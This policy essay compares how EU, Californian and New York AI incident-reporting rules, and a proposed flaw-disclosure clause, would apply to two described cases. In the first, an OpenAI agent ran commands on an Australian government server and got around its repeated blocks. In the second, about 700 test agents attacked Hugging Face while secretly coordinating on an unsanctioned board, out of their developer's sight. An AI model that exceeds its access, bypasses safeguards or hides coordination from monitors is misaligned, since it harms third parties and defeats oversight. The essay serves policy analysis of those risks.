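OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after the breach. It took up to 55 days to discover the breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in the government. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

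The table below assumes that each law applied to the same events, that New York's law was already in force, and that OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August.

| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline if so | How late the email was |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code | Unclear | 17 August | 24 days |
| California | Probably not | 27 August | 14 days |
| New York | Probably not | 15 August | 26 days |

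It is unclear whether EU rules required a report, for two reasons. First, the Code and the Act treat cybersecurity breaches differently. The agent ran commands on a government server, which looks like a cyberattack under the Code, but nobody died, no essential service stopped, and there is no evidence of serious harm to property. Second, the model was unreleased. Signatories of the Code promise to track and report incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, but the Act's duties apply to providers of models on the EU market. The case for a report would be stronger if the agent ran on a version of a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe.

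If the breach was not a serious incident, it could still be a near miss. OpenAI would then have had to consider whether its Model Report was still valid, but the Code would not have set a firm deadline for telling the AI Office.

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, since their report forms include questions about internal use. But the breach doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident. It involved no stolen weights, no injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent got around repeated blocks on the portal, but those were the Australian government's controls. To meet the deception test, the agent would have had to deceive OpenAI, and no public evidence suggests that it did.

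The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't have helped either, because it requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their own products, and this flaw was in someone else's server.

The incident-reporting duties in the three AI laws don't require a developer to tell the victim. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office would have received the report first, and Services Australia's counterpart there would have depended on the Office for the warning. But a report to a regulator should at least reach someone who expects it. OpenAI's email described the breach as a security vulnerability and went to an inbox that, according to Tom's Hardware, also receives hoaxes. A framework should require developers to notify both the regulator and the victim, and give them a staffed contact in each government.

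### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents took part, and that agents OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board.

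Under the EU's Code, this case looks more like a serious cybersecurity breach than the Medicare case does, and the report would have been due by 25 July. It is still unclear whether the Act's own definition covers this case.

In California, the closest fit is again deception. Agents that secretly coordinate may be getting around their developer's monitoring, but it is debatable whether using a message board is a "deceptive technique". The exception for tests probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive it. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If all these conditions had been met, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August in California and by 23 July in New York.

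Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company's proposal would expand safeguards, including monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate their models.

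In this case, the victim, Hugging Face, knew about the attack before the developer, OpenAI, did. A report from OpenAI would not have alerted Hugging Face, but officials would have learned from it that AI agents had caused the breach. Other companies running similar tests needed that information.

### Shared reporting formats

A single incident could require separate reports to the EU, California and New York. The state forms require only four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU Code requires nine, including a root cause analysis. A company could write one report to the Code's standard and use it to fill in the state forms, but the deadlines and definitions would still differ.

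The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a common reporting framework for AI incidents that sets out what a report should contain so that governments can compare incidents across borders. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) says it seeks to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with this framework wherever possible. The OECD's terms also cover AI hazards, which can include near misses and many flaws, so a government that adopted them could collect reports of incidents and hazards in the same format.

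Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies that develop advanced AI voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, including vulnerabilities and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers help outsiders compare companies' policies, but they wouldn't have revealed the Medicare breach because they describe procedures rather than individual events.

Neither project can make a company report anything. Both American states have a more practical way to reduce duplication. Their officials can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report.

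### Whether incident duties come too late

The main advantage of a duty to report incidents is that a regulator can check whether a provider complied. The Medicare breach has a date, a victim and server records, so an official can establish when OpenAI knew, count the days and impose a fine. It is much harder to settle how serious a flaw is when nobody has exploited it, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. Incident reports also create a smaller stockpile of unexploited flaws.

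A firm deadline would probably have made a difference in Australia, because OpenAI had no fixed date for telling the government and its own rules allowed delay. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting when its models misbehave, along with six reports, none of which seems to have covered the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", and OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of them as soon as possible. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and that it now notifies affected parties immediately.

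But a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't limit how long the company takes to discover it. In the Medicare case, discovery took up to 55 of the 84 days of delay. OpenAI learned of the breach only because it reviewed its old runs after the Hugging Face attack. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report, so it would have broken none of these deadlines and faced less criticism from Australians. New York's "reasonable belief" test doesn't solve this, because the company still has to learn the facts.

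The EU's Code deals with this better because signatories commit to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. Those sources work best for harm that someone outside the company notices, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare breach.

Requiring companies to monitor their own agents, as OpenAI has proposed for California, addresses that gap more directly. A law could, for example, require developers to review every run with internet access within 30 days and report breaches within 72 hours. If such a review had caught the Medicare breach, the government would have heard about it by 21 July, 51 days earlier than it did. With billions of runs, reviewers would have to rely on automated tools and would miss some cases, so the law should also penalise a company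 more heavily for failing to review its runs than for reviewing them and reporting a breach late.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. A court could still use the facts in a report as evidence.

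Monitoring helps much less with safeguard bypasses, because any harm may come long after the conversation. A duty to report incidents therefore can't replace early reports of the most serious bypasses.

#### Early data

There is almost no evidence yet of how these duties work in practice. Neither the AI Office nor California appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries that give anonymised totals and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. New York's requirement starts a year later. Both states exempt individual reports from public-records requests, so outsiders may never be able to check the totals.

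A low incident count from California would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few serious incidents happened, that companies missed them, or that the definition excluded them, as it probably did the Medicare breach. If the Office's summary also included the number of reports it rejected and the reasons, legislators could see what the definition leaves out.

Legislators may change the rules before much data is available. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further AI safety laws, including continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

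## How voluntary guidance could become a requirement

NIST's draft misuse guidelines cover flaws that nobody has exploited, which the incident laws leave out, but providers don't have to follow them. International standards for handling reports of software flaws were similarly voluntary. In 2020, the US government required its civilian agencies to adopt disclosure policies. The results of that requirement are probably the best available evidence of what a binding rule for AI providers could achieve.

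### How the software rules became binding

In late 2019, federal agencies differed in how they ran disclosure programmes, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could already change this through its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. Federal law lets the department issue compulsory directions to civilian agencies, as CISA's notice of the draft directive (2019) explains. Manfra (2019) wrote in *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together* that, to CISA's knowledge, nobody had ever required individual organisations to maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy.

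CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) gave federal agencies 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy must let anyone report, including anonymously, and can't limit testing to vetted people or US citizens. The agency must authorise good-faith research and promise not to pursue legal action over it. It can ask a reporter to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited time. It can't submit reported flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the government decides whether to keep a flaw secret for its own use.

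The directive sets no deadline for fixing flaws. Agencies set their own targets, but CISA recommends acknowledging a report within three business days, assessing it within seven days and resolving it within 90 days. Agencies must also tell CISA immediately about new flaws in commercial products if those flaws are likely to affect others in government or industry. AI providers need similar notice when a flaw found in another provider's model also affects their own.

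Three months after CISA acted, Congress passed the *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020*, which gave NIST 180 days to write disclosure guidelines for agencies and their contractors, aligned with the international standards where practicable. NIST published the final version, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* by Schaffer, Mell and colleagues (2023), almost two and a half years after the Act. The document describes a group of federal bodies that coordinates reports across government, and local offices that deal with individual systems. Organisations outside government can choose whether to use it.

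Since December 2022, the Act has also barred an agency from buying or using an internet-connected device if the agency's chief information officer finds that the device prevents compliance with NIST's guidelines. The agency can waive the ban for national security or research, or if it has secured the device in another effective way. The ban covers devices with sensors or moving parts, such as cameras and industrial controls, but not conventional computers. It therefore doesn't apply to chatbots, although the guidelines for contractors cover information systems in general.

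### What the rules achieved

Soon after the March 2021 deadline, over 90% of cabinet-level agencies had published a vulnerability disclosure policy, according to Duo's *Majority of Federal Agencies Have Adopted VDPs*. By 2023, all 101 agencies under the directive had one, and more than 93% applied it to all their systems, a CISA official said in FedScoop's *CISA still working with some agencies to fully follow federal vulnerability disclosure policy rules*. The official also said the policies had helped agencies deal with more than 3,000 vulnerabilities.

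CISA also runs a shared reporting platform, which 40 agency programmes had joined by the time of its first annual report. CISA's *VDP Platform 2022 Annual Report Showcases Platform's Success* counts over 1,330 valid reports and says agencies had fixed about 85% of them. SC Magazine reports that fixes took 38 days on average. That average probably leaves out flaws that agencies hadn't yet fixed, in which case the true delay was longer.

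All these figures come from CISA, which has an interest in the directive's success, and nobody seems to have compared the agencies with similar organisations that had no such rule. Some of the flaws might have been found anyway. Still, it's unlikely that so many agencies would have published policies at about the same time without an order. There is strong evidence that the rule created reporting channels, but weaker evidence that it made systems safer.

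The purchasing ban went less smoothly. In November 2022, days before the ban took effect, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still had no waiver process. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024) reported that nine agencies didn't expect to finish an inventory of their connected devices on time, and that OMB had given Congress incorrect data on waivers because it hadn't checked what agencies told it. MeriTalk reported that only three agencies had completed their inventories.

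CISA requires every agency to post its policy at a standard address on its website, so that CISA can scan for missing ones, and it may email an agency's security contact to see whether anyone replies. OMB, by contrast, depended on agencies to describe their own purchases correctly. Two cases can't prove that easy checks make a rule work, but anyone drafting an AI rule should prefer duties that an outsider can test.

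### Five routes for AI

A government has several ways to make NIST's AI guidance a requirement. They differ mostly in who checks compliance and what a company loses if it doesn't comply.

| Route | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of federal contracts | The agency that buys the product | The company can lose the contract |
| Legal defence for following NIST guidance, as in Texas | A court, if the state sues | The company loses the defence, but pays nothing for ignoring the guidance itself |
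| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California | The state attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Outside audit, as in Illinois | An independent auditor | A bad audit, which matters only if the state or customers act on it |
| Voluntary agreement, such as the White House Accord | Whoever the signatories accept | Mainly damage to reputation |

#### Contracts

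Agencies can't currently use directive 20-01 to make a supplier adopt a disclosure policy. The *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would require many contractors to have such a policy, consistent with NIST's guidelines. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), the Senate version would use the government's general purchasing rules to extend agencies' existing requirements to contractors. A contractor that knowingly made a false claim about its policy to get paid could face a fraud suit.

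Large AI providers sell to the government, so this route could reach them without a new regulator. But the bill relies on guidelines for security vulnerabilities, which probably don't include jailbreaks that only produce dangerous text, so an AI clause would have to name those flaws. The clause also wouldn't apply to developers that don't sell to the government, including many that give their models away.

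#### A legal defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional misuses, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. A company has a defence if it discovered its violation through feedback from others or adversarial testing. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework.

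The part about feedback is more interesting here because it rewards a company for reading outside reports. But the defence covers only violations of the Texas law, so it wouldn't help a provider if an injured user sued for negligence. It also refers to the Generative AI Profile, which contains little about flaw reports, and not to the draft misuse guidelines, which Texas legislators could hardly have relied on because NIST might never finish them.

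#### Published frameworks and audits

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer incorporates national standards, so NIST's guidance could become part of it. If a company promised in its framework to acknowledge flaw reports within three days and then ignored them, the state could fine it. However, each company chooses its own commitments, and a company that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less.

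Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor could pick 20 flaw reports at random, trace what happened to each, and check whether the company followed its policy. A state official who reads only public documents can't do this. But if the policy promises only to respond "as appropriate", the auditor has nothing to measure, so audits work best alongside a rule that sets numerical requirements.

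Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Companies might then look for the most lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, auditors would enrol with the state, which would also accept complaints about their conduct.

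#### Voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but the promise would have to be specific enough to establish that a company had broken it.

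An agreement like this can be reached quickly and may settle practical questions before a law does. For example, an auditor appointed under the accord could check how a company handles flaw reports. But none of the three commitments gives outside researchers an address for reporting flaws, and companies that haven't signed the accord have no obligations under it.

### A worked clause

In Practice 6.4 of its draft guidelines, NIST recommends a disclosure policy and a safe harbour for researchers, but it doesn't set deadlines or provide a way for reports to reach other companies. The following version of the practice could go into a contract or a statute.

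1. **Scope.** Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model to the public, or publishes its weights, must accept reports of flaws from anyone, including anonymous reporters. This covers behaviour that breaches a safety, security or other policy, whether or not there is an attacker.
2. **Reply.** The provider acknowledges each report within three business days. Within 14 days of receipt it tells the reporter whether it accepts the flaw, how serious it is, and why.
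3. **Protection.** The provider authorises good-faith testing through ordinary use of its product and will not sue over it. If it suspends an account, it gives a reason and hears an appeal. It may ask reporters to delay publication for up to 90 days and to withhold dangerous prompts for longer. It may not stop them from telling the coordinator or another affected provider.
4. **Threshold.** A flaw is serious if it repeatedly gives attackers substantial help with causing death, serious injury or major damage, compared with what they could do if no model had the flaw. It is also serious if it could kill or seriously injure ordinary users without an attacker.
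5. **Other providers.** Within two days of confirming a serious flaw, the provider sends the coordinator what it needs to test other models. The coordinator warns every provider whose model fails.
6. **Government.** Within five days of confirming it, the provider sends the responsible agency a summary without working prompts. If there is evidence of malicious use, it sends both notices within 24 hours, and any real help to attackers is enough to make the flaw serious. Agencies may use the summary only for defence.
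7. **Statistics.** Every three months the provider publishes how many reports it received and accepted, the median times to reply and repair, and how many accepted flaws are more than 90 days old. It counts a repair only after the model passes a test with new prompts.
8. **Enforcement.** The regulator may send test reports and inspect records. Missing a deadline is a breach, but an honest mistake about severity is not.

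Some of these terms have good precedents, whereas others are guesses that a government should expect to revise.

| Term | What rests on evidence | What is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All 101 agencies opened a channel to the general public | Including every kind of AI flaw, since nobody knows how many reports would arrive |
| Reply | Three business days is CISA's recommendation for software | 14 days for an assessment, twice CISA's figure, because AI flaws take more testing |
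| Protection | Agencies already give the legal promise, and researchers say account bans deter them | The appeal, and how long reporters withhold dangerous prompts |
| Threshold | Very little, because no severity scale has a record of use | Nearly all of it |
| Other providers | In the 2025 jailbreak case, X heard 33 days after the first companies | Two days |
| Government | EU and Chinese deadlines show that fast notice is possible, not that it helps | Five days, and what the summary leaves out |
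| Statistics | Agencies have reported similar figures to CISA every quarter | Publishing them, and the test for a repair |
| Enforcement | CISA uses scans and may send test emails | The size of any penalty |

#### A large closed provider

Suppose the researcher with the three-provider bypass reports it to one large company, which uses all the time the clause allows. She gets a reply within three business days and a rating on day 14. The coordinator receives the prompts on day 16. If testing takes two days, the other two providers learn of the bypass on day 18, and the government on day 19. A careful company could move much faster, but even the slowest lawful schedule is better than a system in which the other two providers never learn of it.

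The workload is manageable for a company of this size. For illustration, if it receives 10,000 reports a year and spends 15 minutes sorting each, that takes 2,500 hours. If 5% of the reports need two full days of testing, that adds 8,000 hours. Together, this is about the work of six full-time staff. A company with hundreds of millions of users might receive many more reports, but it could group duplicates.

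The clause is weakest at its severity threshold, because a company that wants to avoid notices can rate flaws just below it and call this an honest mistake. The regulator would need government testers to recheck a sample of ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another check, in which an independent expert hears appeals over severity. The company's leaders would have to personally approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the published statistics would include these decisions. A regulator could treat a long run of overruled appeals as evidence of bad faith.

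#### A small company

A company with 12 employees adapts a downloadable model to give tax advice and sells access to it. It might get 40 flaw reports a year, which would take perhaps 20 hours to sort. It can publish a disclosure policy, promise not to sue people who report flaws, and reply within three business days if someone covers the inbox during holidays.

An organization with no weapons experts can't judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so the clause should let it send a suspected serious flaw to the coordinator without rating its severity. Quarterly statistics would be a mistake because a report of "one serious flaw, still open" would show attackers where to look, so a yearly total would be safer.

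Small companies should not be exempt from the notices, because a small team can release a very capable model with flaws as dangerous as anyone else's. The notice duties should depend on what the model can do, while how often a company must report statistics and how much it can be fined can depend on its revenue.

#### An open-weight developer

The clause is least suited to models whose weights the developer publishes, because people run them on their own computers and have no accounts to suspend. For these models, the safe harbour should instead override any licence term that forbids testing. The coordinator should also warn companies that host the model so that they can add filters.

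The threshold causes a harder problem, because a skilled user who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards by training it further. A new jailbreak may add little to what that user can already do. In that case, reporting every bypass would not be very useful. The developer could instead disclose once, at release, how easily people can remove the safeguards and what the model can do without them. After that, it would report jailbreaks that also work on other companies' models and flaws that hurt honest users, such as prompt injections.

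Repair statistics should separately list flaws that the developer has fixed only in newer versions. If the developer is anonymous or abroad, the regulator may have nobody to fine, but it could still apply the clause to companies that offer the model commercially.

### Cost and box-ticking

Security executive Katie Moussouris raised the problem of workload soon after the March 2021 deadline for publishing policies. She told Duo that agencies were starting with scope and rules and skipping the preparation. The State Department had listed all its public systems at once, so a single flaw in a popular open-source component could lead to a separate report for every system that used it. AI developers can face the same problem, because a new jailbreak wording can produce hundreds of similar reports in a day.

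Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told FedScoop that disclosure policies are relatively efficient and cost-effective, but HackerOne has a financial interest in that claim because it sells services for running them. CISA addressed the cost more usefully by letting agencies start with one system and giving them two years to include the rest. It also offered a shared platform, which saved many agencies from building their own. An AI rule could similarly begin with each provider's main product, and a coordinator could offer small companies a ready-made form.

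Box-ticking is also a risk. Test reports reduce it because the regulator can see whether the company gives a reasoned answer within 14 days, but companies may still learn to give quick, empty reasons. Auditors who trace individual reports should catch some of these, and the requirement to test repairs with new prompts should also help.

### Records that could end up in court

A more serious objection is that the clause could make providers less willing to document flaws. To prove negligence, an injured person usually has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger. A confirmed report with a severity rating is good evidence that the company knew.

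Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits already keeps some companies from answering reports, and they offer some evidence that companies care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, and later withdrew its support after public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. This shows that liability matters to at least one company, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it.

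US courts face a similar problem when a company repairs something after an accident. Federal rules of evidence generally prevent the injured person from using the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might not make repairs. That rule doesn't cover a warning the company received before the accident.

Legislators could extend the idea by keeping notices to the coordinator and the government out of civil lawsuits, so that a company would gain nothing in court by withholding one. The original report and the company's own records should still be usable as evidence, so that the company has a reason to fix the flaw. If a provider knew for a year that its chatbot recommended lethal drug doses and did nothing, the family of someone who died should be able to prove it.

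The clause also makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. Everyone who reports a flaw gets a dated acknowledgement, so an outsider can prove that the company received the warning even if its staff did not record it. A company that keeps no record of a warning breaches the clause and probably looks worse to a jury than one that investigated. Some lawyers may still advise clients to write vague assessments, and no rule of evidence will entirely prevent that.

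### State law, federal law and Congress

If several states adopted such a clause with different deadlines, a provider would have to meet the strictest deadline everywhere or run several processes for the same report. States can reduce this problem by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard, as California and New York do for incident reports, but no such federal standard exists for flaws.

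The federal government has opposed some state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court or Congress can, so a state statute on AI flaws might not last. A purchasing condition is safer from legal challenge, because a state that sets terms for its own contracts is acting largely as a customer, but it reaches fewer companies than a statute.

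No federal statute appears to require AI providers to accept flaw reports, or to notify anyone of a flaw that nobody has exploited. The contractor bill is the closest proposal. According to CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors*, an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in November 2024 but got no further. The House passed the current version in March 2025, and Senators Mark Warner and James Lankford then reintroduced the Senate version. The Senate does not appear to have passed it.

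This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill lapses if the Senate hasn't passed it by then. If it became law, OMB would have 180 days to make recommendations, and officials would then have to change the purchasing rules before contractors had to do anything. NIST took almost two and a half years to produce guidelines that Congress had wanted in six months, so a similar duty for AI flaws would probably not take effect before 2028.
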